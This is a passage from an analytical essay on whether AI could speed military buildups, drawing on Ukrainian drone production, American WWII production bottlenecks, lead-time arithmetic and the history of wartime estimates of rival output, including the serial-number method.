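Ukraine has gone in the opposite direction since 2022, building large numbers of simple weapons. Many are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers by watching video from an onboard camera. In 2024 the government signed contracts for 1.6 million drones of various types at an average price of about $1,700, based on figures in *Game of drones* (2025) from the Polish research institute OSW. A $146 million fighter costs about as much as 86,000 of these drones.

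The industry grew quickly. OSW counts 41 new aircraft companies in 2022 and 183 in 2024, nearly all of them involved in drones. The value of the industry's output tripled over those two years, before adjusting for inflation.

Official drone figures measure several different things. The first two rows below come from OSW. The others come from Hubina's *Ukraine's Armed Forces obtain 3 million FPV drones in 2025* (2025), Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Produce Over 7 Million Drones in 2026*, the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine's Defense Industry in 2025* (2026), and Struck-Feshchenko's *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* (2026).

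| Period | Drones | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2.2 million | Estimated output, all types |
| 2025 | Over 4.5 million | Forecast output, all types |
| 2025 | 3 million | FPV drones the armed forces received |
| 2026 | Over 7 million | Planned output, all types |
| January 2026 | Over 8 million a year | Capacity, FPV drones only |
| July 2026 | 10 million a year | Output according to President Zelensky |

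If the output figures are right, production roughly doubled in 2025 and roughly doubled again by mid-2026. That growth rate is close to the average for American fighter output from 1940 to 1944, and much higher than Epoch AI's multiplier of 1.32 for FPV drones worldwide.

The figures are hard to check. OSW reports that public tenders accounted for only 15.4 billion of the 114 billion hryvnias in the 2024 contracts, and that the rest were secret. In October 2026 the Kyiv Independent ran the headline *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*. But according to the article (Powers, 2026), the ministry had announced that deliveries to its procurement agency were almost 3.7 times as high as a year earlier, which is an increase of about 270 percent. The agency supplied 2.4 million of the 3 million FPV drones in 2025, so its deliveries could also grow if it took over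 purchases that others used to make.

Ukraine's output also depends on China's much larger industry, which supplies its manufacturers with motors, batteries, electronics and about 90 percent of the fibre-optic cable that guides some drones. Ukraine imported nearly 600,000 finished light drones from China in 2024. Many goods arrive through other countries, especially Poland, so a Chinese ban on sales to Ukraine alone might have little effect. A country in conflict with China could not count on the same supply.

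Raw numbers overstate the military value of cheap drones as much as they understate that of modern aircraft. Ukraine's defence minister announced 819,737 successful drone strikes in 2025, all confirmed by video, according to Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Drone Troops Claim Big Russian Kill Scores*. Dividing that year's FPV deliveries by the number of strikes gives 3.7 drones per hit, and using the forecast for all drones instead gives 5.5. These ratios are rough because some drones survive to fly again and others were still in storage. A hit also may not destroy its target. OSW cites estimates that 60 to 80 percent of FPV strikes fail to do so, and that jamming stopped up to three-quarters of the drones both sides used in 2024.

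Even a very cheap weapon becomes more complicated once an opponent adapts to it. Russia responded to jamming by steering drones through a cable that unwinds behind them. It introduced these cable-guided drones in the summer of 2024 and was using them on a large scale by early 2025. They cannot be jammed, but they cost more, need larger batteries and carry less explosive. Ukraine first concentrated on software that lets a drone follow its target over the last few hundred metres, which requires better cameras and processors.

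### Which parts of a disarming force could be cheap

A force able to threaten a nuclear deterrent would probably need both simple and complex equipment. The American figures below come from CSIS's August 2026 analysis of munitions production.

| Possible component | Closest existing product | Price or production rate |
|---|---|---|
| Small drones and decoys | Ukrainian drones | About $1,700 each; 10 million a year claimed |
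| Long-range strike drones | American LUCAS, range 500 miles | $55,000 each |
| Low-cost cruise missiles | American ground-launched missiles | 10,000 due by the start of 2030 |
| Ballistic missile interceptors | THAAD | 96 a year; 400 planned |

At Ukraine's claimed rate, a million small drones would take about five weeks to build. A thousand THAAD interceptors would take more than ten years at the current rate and two and a half years at the planned rate. A force that needed both would have to wait for the interceptors.

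In 2025 Ukraine used drones to attack part of Russia's nuclear arsenal, its strategic aircraft, at their bases. Aircraft parked in the open are much easier to reach and damage than missiles in hardened silos or submarines at sea, so this success does not mean that a force able to destroy those missiles and submarines would be cheap.

Underwater sensors could fall into either class. A simple listening device might need little more than a microphone, a battery and a radio in a waterproof case. A sensor that had to detect a quiet submarine from far away, survive for years and report without revealing its position would be much harder to make. Less capable sensors might be cheaper, but it would take more of them to cover the same area.

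Interceptors might also move into the cheaper class. The US Missile Defense Agency wants one that costs less than $750,000 for use against ballistic and hypersonic missiles. That limit is still 7.5 times the price in Pimpale's example, and low price targets often rise during development. The Air Force's programme for a cheap uncrewed combat aircraft began with a goal of $3 million each. Eight years later, the expected price of its successor was $25 million to $30 million.

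## Which production bottlenecks AI could relax

Whether a complicated weapon stays slow to build depends on what holds up its production. AI could make up for a shortage of engineers much more easily than for a shortage of aluminium. The United States ran into nearly every kind of shortage between 1940 and 1945, usually one after another.

After the fall of France in June 1940, the United States was short of factories and machine tools, according to *War Production in 1944* (1945) by the War Production Board, the agency that directed American war production. Once the tools were in place, factories could use more metal than the mills produced. When the metal arrived, bearings, valves and small electric motors ran short, and by 1944 the main shortage was labour. In the first 20 months after Pearl Harbor, more items missed their schedules than met them.

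Ending one shortage therefore raised output only until another shortage limited it. The table gives an example of each bottleneck and what AI might change, first with people doing the physical work and then with robots able to do it. The last two columns are judgements.

| Bottleneck | Wartime or Cold War case | AI without capable robots | What capable robots would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers and draughtsmen | Willow Run took about two years to reach high output, partly because of poor drawings | Could remove most of the shortage | Little |
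| Managers and scheduling | Metal rationing became compulsory 19 months after Pearl Harbor | Could remove much of it, given good data | Little |
| Skilled workers | The aircraft workforce took over three years to reach its peak | Faster training, better instructions | Extra workers, once factories have built the robots |
| Machine tools | First major American shortage, from mid-1940 | Faster tool design, fuller use of existing tools | Faster toolmaking, quicker changes of product |
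| Factory construction | 7 to 10 months for each unit of a large rubber plant | Faster design and ordering | Faster building and installation |
| Metals | Aluminium output rose sixfold in four years | Less waste | Faster building of mines and mills |
| Rubber | About four years from first plans to mass production | Earlier choice of a workable process | Faster building of plants |
| Electric power | Shortages hit Soviet arms plants in late 1941 | Better choice of who gets power | Faster building of power stations |
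| Testing | American missiles of the 1950s took about five years to enter service | Fewer failed designs, faster analysis | More tests at once |
| Crew training | Untrained reinforcements did little for convoy SC 118 | Better simulators | Fewer crew, if the weapons run themselves |

### Engineers, managers and workers

In February 1939 the British air minister, Kingsley Wood, told Parliament that rapid expansion had left the aircraft industry short of skilled aeronautical engineers (Hansard, 1939). Aircraft companies and government centres were training more as quickly as they could. A country with capable AI might not have to wait for such training. Pimpale expects one engineer to do the work of many by giving most tasks to AI and doing only those it cannot, such as running experiments. But in June 2026 he described AI assistance as fairly mature in software and much less developed in other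 kinds of engineering.

Changing a design takes more than engineering. The War Production Board listed the other steps: placing new orders for materials and parts, making the new parts, retraining workers and changing over the production line. AI could produce the drawings and orders within hours, but people would still have to do the rest unless robots could do it.

Skilled workers were hard to replace once they had left. In the summer of 1944 aircraft companies expected the war in Europe to end soon and cut their orders for aluminium sheet, so the mills let workers go. When orders jumped in December, the mills could not rehire fast enough. AI could teach new workers more quickly and direct them on the job, as in the first stage of the industrial explosion that Forethought describes. A factory could also leave robots idle for months without losing them to another employer.

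Someone would have to build the robots first, however, and current output is far below what companies hope for. Denain and Rivière estimated in April 2026 that RoboFab, a factory owned by Agility Robotics, was making 150 to 500 humanoids a year, or 1.5 to 5 percent of its stated target of 10,000.

### The Controlled Materials Plan

The best wartime case of a planning problem is the American government's attempt to ration scarce metal. It first gave each contract a priority rating, and manufacturers had to complete A-1 orders before A-2 orders. *The Paradox of Planning* (Landon-Lane and Rockoff, 1996) describes how this broke down. Officials gave A-1 ratings to almost everything, and contractors passed them on to their suppliers. The government split A-1 into ten grades and later added higher ratings, up to AAA. But the ratings did not increase the supply of metal, and by the spring of 1942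 the system had clearly failed.

The Controlled Materials Plan, announced in November 1942, rationed steel, copper and aluminium. The Army, the Navy and five other agencies told the War Production Board how much they needed. The Board compared the total with the expected supply and gave each agency an allotment. The agencies divided these among their main contractors, who passed numbered allotments, in effect ration tickets, down to suppliers and finally to the mills.

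In the last quarter of 1943, the agencies asked for 19.6 million tons of carbon steel when the expected supply was 15.4 million. The Board allotted 16.7 million, and the agencies passed on 15.9 million to their contractors.

The information needed for this simple arithmetic was hard to get. The War Production Board's *Controlled Materials Plan* (1942) includes instructions for bills of materials, which list the metal that goes into each product. The Board replaced part of its first instructions within two weeks. The U.S. Naval Institute's *raw materials distribution* noted in January 1943 that nobody had yet worked out how to collect the facts about requirements. The Board also struggled to find experienced staff, which may be why the plan did not become compulsory until July 1943.

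AI could have done much of this work by reading the bills of materials, comparing them with orders and stocks, and recalculating the allotments every day. But the agencies had good reason to exaggerate their needs, since they expected the Board to cut their requests. The office that allocated aluminium to aircraft makers seems to have overstated its requirements for two quarters. AI might have caught this by checking claims against past use, but only if the factories had kept honest records.

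Landon-Lane and Rockoff find that the plan came too late to solve America's production problems, though many historians have credited it with doing so. Munitions output had already reached 86 percent of its wartime peak when the plan became compulsory, and copper production had peaked a month earlier. Their statistical tests show output growing faster from January 1942 and slower from around the end of 1943, with no general acceleration when the plan took effect. They suspect that production started slowly mostly because factories took time to build.

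Labour productivity in the shipyards, which used a lot of steel, rose about 12 percent between July 1943 and its first peak. Landon-Lane and Rockoff treat this as the most the plan could have contributed there, and think its actual contribution was much smaller. Munitions output grew 1.78-fold between 1942 and 1943, so a one-time gain of 12 percent would have equalled less than two and a half months of growth at that rate.

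These findings cover a plan that began in mid-1943, when metal was no longer very scarce. Better planning could have helped more in 1941 or early 1942, when shortages were worse and the priority ratings were not working. But planning would only have improved how the available metal was used, not increased the supply.

### Tools, factories, metals and power

American mass production relied on machine tools built for a single job. When a plant changed products, it had to shut down, remove the old tools and install new ones. *The U.S. Rubber Famine during World War II* (Field 2023) argues that these changeovers were the main reason manufacturing productivity fell sharply between 1941 and 1942. AI could design new tools faster and find idle ones in other factories. Versatile robots might need only new instructions for some jobs, although a machine built for one task will often do it faster.

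Construction competed with weapons production for steel and workers. The War Production Board put the value of new facilities, including roads and housing, at $21.8 billion in 1942 and $9.3 billion in 1944. As builders completed projects begun up to two years earlier, they freed workers and materials for making metals and munitions. An AI-driven buildup would face the same trade-off if it had to build factories first.

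AI could speed up design, permits and ordering, but Forethought thinks building a factory in weeks would probably require significant technological progress, even with robots as capable as human workers.

Among metals, too, output grew fastest from a small base. The multipliers below follow from the Board's figures.

| Metal | Period | Increase in output | Average annual multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
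| Magnesium | 1939–44 | Nearly 50-fold | 2.2 |
| Aluminium | 1939–43 | About 6-fold | 1.6 |
| Steel | 1940–44 | 33 percent | 1.07 |

The steel figure understates what the industry could have produced, because the Board left several new steel facilities idle in 1944. Aluminium output also stopped growing for lack of demand, and about half of the country's capacity for making the raw metal closed that year. Still, output of a new product that needs a little magnesium can grow much faster than output of one that needs a large share of the nation's steel.

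As with steel, AI could decide which factories should get scarce electricity, a choice Soviet planners had to make after moving their arms plants east, but generating more electricity requires more power stations. Even in Binder's model of a fully automated economy, electricity generation takes about four years to double.

### Synthetic rubber: a missing industry

In early 1942 Japan's conquests in Southeast Asia cut off 97 percent of the American rubber supply. The United States had made only about 8,000 tons of synthetic rubber in 1941. The Polymer Science Learning Center gives the later output of GR-S, the main type used in tyres:

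| Year | GR-S output, tons | Annual multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 1942 | 3,721 | – |
| 1943 | 182,259 | 49 |
| 1944 | 670,268 | 3.7 |
| 1945 | 756,042 | 1.1 |

By Denain and Rivière's count, the synthetic rubber industry took four years to build. More than a year of that was lost before construction began. Field writes that the basic design of the programme was ready by November 1940, and officials had estimated that the plants would take 18 months to build. But Jesse Jones, who controlled the government's lending agencies, doubted the country needed them. He cancelled the programme in February 1941, then agreed to a small version in May after pressure from other officials. When Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, nobody had begun building a plant for butadiene, the hardest ingredient to obtain.

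The government then raised its synthetic rubber target from 40,000 tons a year to 400,000 in January 1942, 700,000 in March and 845,000 in September. It spent about $750 million on 16 plants for butadiene and five for styrene, the two main ingredients, and 17 for the rubber itself, according to ICIS's *History of the synthetic rubber industry* (2008).

Construction was fast once it started. At Institute, West Virginia, the first butadiene unit was running in less than ten months, the first styrene unit in nine and the first rubber unit in seven, according to the West Virginia Encyclopedia. At the peak, nearly 7,000 people worked on the site in 12-hour shifts, seven days a week. Robots might have shortened construction, but it took less than a quarter of the four years.

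The choice of process mattered more. The original plan relied on making butadiene from petroleum, partly by methods untested on a large scale. Farm-state senators pressed for grain alcohol, and in May 1942 the War Production Board moved part of the programme to alcohol after announcing that it had overlooked some distilling capacity. Three large alcohol plants opened in 1943 and made about three-quarters of all butadiene produced by June 1944. One ran about a third above its rated capacity over its first 17 months. The largest petroleum plant opened in February 1944 and ran at roughly half its rated capacity or less until June.

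AI could probably have found the spare distilling capacity sooner and compared the two processes more carefully, but it might not have predicted every fault in an untried plant. The Rubber Survey Committee, which Roosevelt appointed in August 1942, dealt with that uncertainty by recommending a six-month delay in work on one more grain-based plant, so that the builders could use the latest information to choose the process.

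Better analysis might not have changed Jones's mind, since other officials had already told him and Roosevelt how serious the risk was. If construction had begun in November 1940 and gone at the same pace, the rubber would have arrived about a year earlier.

A larger stockpile could have avoided the problem. Field calculates that another 1.34 million tons of stored natural rubber would have replaced everything the synthetic plants made during the war. A state preparing a buildup in peacetime could likewise store materials it could not produce quickly.

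### Processes that take their own time

Congress also tried to grow rubber at home, voting in March 1942 to plant guayule, a desert shrub that contains rubber and takes about four years to mature. The government ploughed most of the crop under before it could yield much. Better planning or more labour would not have made the shrubs grow much faster, so the country had to get its rubber another way.

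The propellant in a solid rocket motor has to cure after workers pour it into the casing, which slows production. FPRI's *Scaling Patriot Production* puts the lead time of a PAC-3 MSE interceptor at 24 months and that of its rocket motor at 30. It attributes these times partly to curing and partly to the years it takes to approve a new supplier's parts.

A plant's output of motors depends on how many it can cure at once. If each motor occupies a curing station for T days and the plant has n stations, it can make

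n / T motors a day

With 100 stations and a hypothetical curing time of ten days, the plant could make ten motors a day. Doubling the number of stations would double output, although each motor would still take ten days to cure. AI could help keep every station full, and robots could help build more stations. A faster-curing propellant would shorten that time, but engineers would have to test the new motor.

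Qualification tests show that a part can survive the conditions it will face. AI could plan the tests, analyse the results, write the reports and reject weak designs before anyone built them. But a test that requires a part to run for 1,000 hours without failing would still take about six weeks. Engineers can test many parts at once, or use heat and vibration to imitate years of wear, though an accelerated test may miss faults that appear only with age.

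Redesigning a weapon can avoid a slow process, but the new design needs its own development and tests. Lockheed Martin has proposed a cheaper version of the Patriot interceptor, the PAC-3 ACE. Defense One (2026) reports that the missile will not fly until early 2028 and will enter production 18 months later. The Pentagon had not ordered it when the article appeared in August.

Simpler weapons may avoid more of the delay. CSIS notes that the Pentagon has requested 1,000 missiles for 2027 under one low-cost programme, FAMM, and more than 5,000 for 2028. These are plans, so they do not yet show that manufacturers can build a cheap design on that schedule.

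Some processes are slow only because nobody has had to hurry, as Soviet workers showed with the heavy press at Chelyabinsk. But newly installed equipment may not work, as the US Army found with its shell plant in Texas. AI might diagnose faults in a new plant faster, provided the plant had enough sensors and someone could make the repairs.

Training crews also takes time. At the end of 1938 the US Army's air arm had about 21,700 people and fewer than 500 first-line combat planes, according to *The Army Air Forces in World War II*. It planned to have 48,000 people and 5,500 planes of all types by June 1941, which meant more than doubling its personnel while learning to use new aircraft. Simulators could give individuals much more practice before the weapons arrived. Units would still have to train together, and autonomous weapons would need joint trials with the sensors and commanders they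 depended on.

### What a partial speed-up is worth

The lead times that Cancian and Park give for the JASSM cruise missile can show how much AI might save. The stages take 6 months for the contract, 36 until the first delivery and 11 until the last, or 53 in all. Suppose AI makes the contract stage ten times faster, along with a share f of the second stage, and leaves everything else unchanged. The total in months is then

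0.6 + 36(1 − f) + 3.6f + 11 = 47.6 − 32.4f

If AI speeds up half of the second stage, the 53 months become about 31. The last column below shows the result if AI did its share of the work instantly.

| Share of second stage that AI speeds up | Total if ten times faster | Total if instant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.6 months | 47 months |
| 25% | 39.5 months | 38 months |
| 50% | 31.4 months | 29 months |
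| 75% | 23.3 months | 20 months |
| 90% | 18.4 months | 14.6 months |
| 100% | 15.2 months | 11 months |

The range of tasks AI can do matters much more than how fast it does them. If AI speeds up half of the stage, going from ten times faster to instant saves only 2.4 months, while speeding up another quarter of the stage tenfold saves 8.1 months.

Amdahl's Law implies that the work AI doesn't speed up will soon take up most of the time. When AI speeds up 50 percent of the second stage, the untouched work takes 29 of the 31.4 months, including 18 in that stage. Once AI speeds up more than about 70 percent of the stage, the 11 months of deliveries are the longest remaining part. Shortening the deliveries means making more missiles each month, which may require more tools, workers and parts.

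For a missile already in production, the share of the 36 months that AI could speed up without robots may be well below half. The design is finished, so most of that time probably goes to physical work and to waiting behind other orders. The share should be larger for a new weapon, but it would also need time for development and testing.

The calculation assumes that each step starts when the previous one ends. When steps run at the same time, the slowest one determines the delivery date. If a missile's motor takes 30 months and its other parts take 24, making the other parts ten times faster does not speed up delivery. FPRI expects interceptors funded in April 2026 to arrive in mid-2028 at the earliest. That is less than 30 months later, so deliveries that early would presumably need motors ordered in advance.

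## How well wartime rivals estimated each other's output

A buildup that takes years gives rivals time to respond only if they notice it and judge its size roughly correctly. Wartime governments often misjudged their rivals' output. In August 1942 American and British intelligence agencies thought Germany was making 1,550 tanks a month, when it was making 342.

*An Empirical Approach to Economic Intelligence in World War II* (Ruggles and Brodie, 1947) describes how the agencies arrived at such figures. Some analysts projected prewar German output using British or American experience. Others estimated how many units the German army had and multiplied by the equipment each was supposed to have. Spies and prisoners supplied so many contradictory reports that an analyst could find support for almost any figure, so analysts usually chose one that seemed reasonable.

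In early 1943 the Economic Warfare Division of the American embassy in London began studying the serial numbers on captured German equipment instead. The table compares both kinds of estimate with German records that became available after the war.

| Monthly tank output | Agencies' estimate, August 1942 | Serial-number estimate | German records |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1940 | 1,000 | 169 | 122 |
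| June 1941 | 1,550 | 244 | 271 |
| August 1942 | 1,550 | 327 | 342 |

Allied intelligence agencies' estimates of monthly German tank production were four and a half to eight times actual output. The American embassy in London's estimates, based on serial numbers, were 39 percent too high for June 1940, 10 percent too low for June 1941 and 4 percent too low for August 1942. But the embassy's analysts had the advantage of working later, and made their June 1940 estimate at least two and a half years after the tanks were built.

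The German records in the table also leave out self-propelled guns, which bring the total for 1942 to about 520 vehicles a month.

### Estimating a total from serial numbers

Suppose a factory numbers its tanks 1, 2, 3 and so on, and an enemy captures k of them at random. If the highest number among them is m, a good estimate of the total built, N, is

N = m + m/k − 1

The total must be at least m, the highest serial number captured, and is probably higher because the newest tank is unlikely to be among those captured. The formula therefore adds the average gap between captured numbers to m. If k tanks were captured, the m − k missing numbers below m are divided among k gaps, so the average gap is m/k − 1.

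If four captured tanks have the numbers 19, 40, 42 and 60, then m is 60, k is 4, and the estimate is 60 + 15 − 1 = 74.

With only four captured tanks, the true total could plausibly be anywhere from 60 to about 127. If the factory had built more than that, there would be less than a 5 percent chance that all four tanks had numbers of 60 or below. With 20 captured tanks, the upper limit would be only about 16 percent above the highest number. To estimate the production rate, an analyst also needs totals for two different dates, or dates stamped on the parts.

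Scientific American's *How math helped the Allies win World War II* presents this as the exact formula the Allies used. Ruggles and Brodie's account is more complicated, because the Germans did not number their tanks consecutively. Each new model's numbers started at a round hundred, even if the previous hundred was only partly used. For one early tank, 42 percent of the numbers in the sample fell in the lowest quarter of a hundred and only 10 percent in the highest quarter. The analysts used that pattern to estimate how many numbers the Germans had skipped.

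Gearbox serial numbers were easier to use because each type of tank had only one or two unbroken series. Examining one new tank could be enough to update an estimate.

The analysts also used the Panther tank's rubber-rimmed wheels to estimate its production. Shortly before the Allied landings in France in June 1944, they had only two Panthers to examine. Each had 48 wheels, and each rubber rim carried the number of the mould that had shaped it. The older tank's rims all came from one plant with nine moulds, while the newer tank's came from three companies, one of which had about 80 moulds. After British manufacturers explained how many rims a mould could produce, the analysts estimated that Germany was making about 270 Panthers a month by February 1944, compared with a true figure of 276.

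### When serial numbers mislead

The method requires a representative sample, which collectors did not always provide. They were more interested in tanks than in assault guns (guns mounted on tank chassis), so the analysts underestimated assault-gun output by 71 percent for 1942 and 62 percent for 1943. Numbers from the guns themselves indicated the correct level of output, but the analysts did not adopt those figures.

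Counting parts can also lead analysts to overestimate the output of finished weapons. The numbering of complete V-1 flying bombs was too complicated to interpret, so the analysts counted components and estimated that Germany had made 18,000 bombs in June and July 1944. It had probably made no more than 6,000, because the factories had run short of sheet metal for final assembly. A rival who counted rocket motors today could likewise overestimate missile output if a shortage of seekers were delaying assembly.

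Allied analysts first estimated that Germany had produced 670 V-2 rockets, but the actual total was 1,900. The Germans had numbered their test rockets in a separate series and never fired them at England or Belgium, so the analysts did not see them. Later estimates were within 17 percent of actual production.

A government that knows rivals can estimate its output from serial numbers can defeat the method by assigning the numbers at random. The Germans replaced manufacturers' names with codes after 1940 but kept their serial numbers in order.

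The greatest difficulty for a peacetime rival is getting the serial numbers. The embassy's first tank study used about 1,200 chassis numbers, many of them from logbooks and repair records captured in North Africa. *Zwei Legenden aus dem Dritten Reich* (Wilhelm and de Jong, 1974) reports that German intelligence also recorded the numbers on captured Soviet tanks. But from late 1942 the German army was mostly retreating and captured fewer tanks, so the numbers gave only a minimum for Soviet output.

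### Other estimates

Analysts also used serial numbers to correct a large overestimate of German tyre production. Other methods had put it at 900,000 to 1,200,000 a month, about five to six times the true figure.

The Allies almost certainly greatly underestimated German fighter production in early 1944. An official despatch in The London Gazette (1947) estimates that Germany built 2,950 single-engine fighters between November 1943 and March 1944, compared with a plan for 7,065. The despatch treats the shortfall as a measure of the damage done by bombing. But Germany built an average of 624 Focke-Wulf Fw 190s a month in 1944, and even more Messerschmitt Bf 109s, its other main single-engine fighter. The Allied estimate for both types together averaged only 583 a month from January to March. German output grew during the year, so this comparison does not give the exact error.

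Bombing had also led Germany to spread its aircraft production over more sites. The American *Aircraft Division Industry Report* lists this among the most important effects of the attacks. This dispersal may have made output harder to judge from damage to known factories.

There is little evidence about German estimates of American aircraft output. Moscoe compared one set of German figures with records of fighter production, found the fighter estimate too low, and suspected that the bomber estimate was also too low. The figures were probably for December 1944, because they include 200 to 250 B-29 bombers a month.

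The next table compares these and other estimates with actual output. Where no monthly record is given, the last column uses the average for 1944.

| Output estimated | Source of the estimate | Estimate per month | Actual per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| German tyres, 1943 | Allied agencies, older methods | 900,000–1,200,000 | 186,100 |
| German tyres, early 1943 | Serial numbers, July 1944 | 175,500 | 186,100 |
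| German V-1s, June–July 1944 | Serial numbers on parts | 9,000 | 3,000 at most |
| German single-engine fighters, January–March 1944 | Allied intelligence | 583 | Over 624 (average) |
| Soviet tanks and self-propelled guns, July 1944 | German army weapons office, May 1944 | 1,950 | 2,420 (average) |
| American heavy bombers, probably December 1944 | German intelligence | 1,300 | 1,264 (average) |
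| American fighters, probably December 1944 | German intelligence | 2,600 | 3,241 (average) |

Germany's 1944 estimates were fairly good, but by then it had been fighting against these weapons for years. Its estimates were much worse before it invaded the Soviet Union in 1941.

### Why estimates were too high or too low

Some of the Allied errors are consistent with an assumption that the German economy was already fully mobilized. Analysts who assumed this would overestimate current output and expect no growth, since there would be no industry left to convert. The agencies gave the same figure for tank production in June 1941 and August 1942, while actual output rose by 26 percent. Germany did not build about 1,525 tanks and self-propelled guns a month until 1944.

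American air planners made a similarly flat forecast in 1942. *A.W.P.D.-42 Enemy Order of Battle for Aircraft* puts German air strength at 13,156 aircraft that September and 13,572 in January 1944, an increase of 3 percent. The planners had based their projection of production on the previous three years. German production of combat aircraft quadrupled between 1941 and 1944, although the forecast cannot be compared directly with output because strength also depends on losses.

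Reputation also affected the estimates. Ruggles and Brodie blame the high tank estimates on a "myth of German invincibility" that grew out of the quick victories in Poland and France. The victory in France also made German officers overconfident. Wilhelm and de Jong write that an existing tendency to underrate the Soviet Union turned into contempt, and that army intelligence paid little attention to Soviet technology. According to Megargee's *Rejecting Catastrophe*, the Germans believed the Red Army had 2 million men, but it had more than 5 million by the time they invaded.

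The Germans sometimes overestimated Soviet arms production despite their contempt for the Soviet Union. The German army's handbook on Soviet arms factories, printed in January 1941, greatly overstated tank output, according to Military Review's *German estimates of Soviet military production before the war*. The handbook's newest data were from 1938. If this account is right, the Germans' worst mistake was misjudging how well the Soviet Union would fight and how quickly it could replace its losses.

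Double-counted reports caused trouble later in the war. Foreign Armies East, the German army department that studied Soviet forces, had no reliable information on what each Soviet tank factory produced. It worked backwards from the number of tanks it believed the Red Army had:

Output = final stock − initial stock + losses − imports

Any error in estimating losses therefore became an error in estimating output. Several units might claim the same destroyed tank, and officers had reasons to exaggerate, since reports of heavy fighting helped to justify casualties and requests for replacements. To correct for this, Foreign Armies East subtracted 20 percent from the claims for most of 1942 and 50 percent starting that December. In May 1944 it reduced the deduction to 30 percent, backdated to January, because the Red Army had used about 7,000 fewer tanks that spring than the larger deduction implied.

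The size of the deduction greatly changed the estimate. German units claimed to have put 37,164 Soviet tanks and self-propelled guns out of action in 1943. Deducting 50 percent leaves about 18,600, and deducting 20 percent leaves about 29,700. The difference of about 11,100 is almost half of what Soviet factories built that year.

For aircraft, the department had raised the count of Soviet losses from the 70,256 claimed to 113,744 by the end of 1944, although Soviet factories had built only about 93,000 combat aircraft since the middle of 1941. Wilhelm and de Jong suspect that officials wanted to hide how much less effective German air defences had become.

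### Leaders who rejected the figures

In June 1942, someone secretly recorded part of a conversation in Finland between Hitler and the country's military commander, Carl Gustaf Mannerheim, DW reports. In a transcript on the website Scanalyst, Hitler says that if anyone had told him one state could field 35,000 tanks, he would have called them mad. Yet Soviet factories had built nearly 30,000 tanks in the 1930s alone.

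Several of Hitler's subordinates later said they had warned him. Franz Halder, the army's chief of staff until September 1942, said that Hitler threatened him with his fists when Halder described the Soviet capacity to make tanks, according to the quotation site Quotewise. Hermann Göring, the head of the air force, told an American interviewer that he had thought American potential unusually great and had wanted to keep the United States out of the war. *World War II*, a web page on German assessments of America, reproduces the interview.

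These accounts deserve caution because both men had an interest in blaming Hitler. Wilhelm and de Jong find that Hitler usually agreed with his military experts, even late in the war. In August 1941, Halder himself wrote that the army could easily defeat the Soviet forces before winter if Hitler stopped interfering.

Generals also rejected figures that were better than their own. On August 2, 1944, Reinhard Gehlen, the head of Foreign Armies East, told Heinz Guderian, the new chief of staff, that the Soviet Union could make about 3,000 tanks a month but was using only two-thirds of that capacity, which implied output of about 2,000. Guderian insisted that it was making at least 4,000 to 5,000. Actual output that year averaged about 2,420 a month, so Gehlen's implied figure was 17 percent too low and Guderian's was at least 65 percent too high. But Gehlen could not prove his estimate, and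 his department's methods gave Guderian good reason to doubt it.

### Knowing that a buildup is under way, how large it is, and what it is for

Wartime governments could usually tell that a rival was producing more. The embassy's analysts followed the rise in German tank output, and after studying the Panther they warned the Allies before the landings in France to expect more of these tanks than previously thought. By May 1944 the German army's weapons office knew that both the Soviet Union and the United States were building more tanks than Germany.

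Estimates could get even the direction of change wrong. The Allied estimate of German fighter production fell from 600 a month in November 1943 to 500 in March 1944, yet annual output of the Fw 190 fighter more than tripled between 1943 and 1944.

The size of a rival's output was harder to judge. Analysts often came within about 20 percent when they had enough captured equipment, but could be wrong by a factor of five or more when they didn't. A peacetime rival might be able to watch new factories being built, but factories are a poor guide to output, as the US Army's shell plant in Texas showed.

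Even a perfect count of weapons does not reveal the purpose of a buildup. An interceptor that could protect a city from a small attack could also support a disarming strike by stopping the few enemy missiles that survived it. The wartime record offers little evidence on this problem, since countries already at war knew whom the weapons would be used against.

Before Germany invaded the Soviet Union, some German officers believed that the Red Army was preparing to attack, but the invading troops found no evidence of it. Two months after the invasion began, the intelligence officer of one German army wrote that it was surprising that the enemy had been caught by surprise. Megargee notes that the Germans had overestimated the number of Soviet units in the western border districts by 30 to 50 percent, even though they greatly underestimated the Red Army as a whole. Overestimating a rival's forces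 near the border can make it look more aggressive than it is.

A U.S. Naval Institute article (1948) argued that the United States would not have time to mobilize before its next war, and so needed to know every country's economic war potential in advance. That need would be more urgent if AI made buildups faster.

### How growth makes an estimate out of date

Suppose an estimate of output is accurate but a year old. If output is multiplying by m each year, the current production rate is m times the estimate. The estimate is therefore 33 percent too low when m is 1.5 and 75 percent too low when m is 4.

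The effect on a rival's warning time is larger than you would expect from those percentages. For the country that starts out making 1,000 sensors a year and needs 20,000, the table shows what its rival knows on the day the country finishes, if all the rival's information is exactly one year old.

| | Annual multiplier 1.5 | Annual multiplier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Time to build 20,000 sensors | 65 months | 29 months |
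| Actual production rate at the end | 9,100 a year | 28,700 a year |
| Production rate the rival knows about | 6,100 a year | 7,200 a year |
| Number of sensors the rival knows about | 12,500 | 4,500 |

In the slower buildup, the rival knows of about 63 percent of the sensors when the last one is finished. In the faster one, it knows of about 22 percent and may think the country still has years of work ahead.

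The rival could correct for the delay by multiplying its estimate by m, but it would need to know m to do so. If it always counted half of the true output, it would still get the growth rate right, because the error would be the same every year. Errors that vary from year to year are more serious. If each annual estimate could be 20 percent too high or too low, a rival comparing two of them could put a true multiplier of 4 anywhere between 2.7 and 6.

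Faster reporting would help more. When output is quadrupling each year, an accurate figure becomes 33 percent too low in three and a half months. Some wartime estimates were more recent than that. The embassy's analysts knew Panther production for November 1944 by the following January, and published some V-2 figures within about two weeks. Studies of whole industries took much longer. The analysts' comprehensive tyre report of July 1944 covered production only up to the first quarter of 1943.
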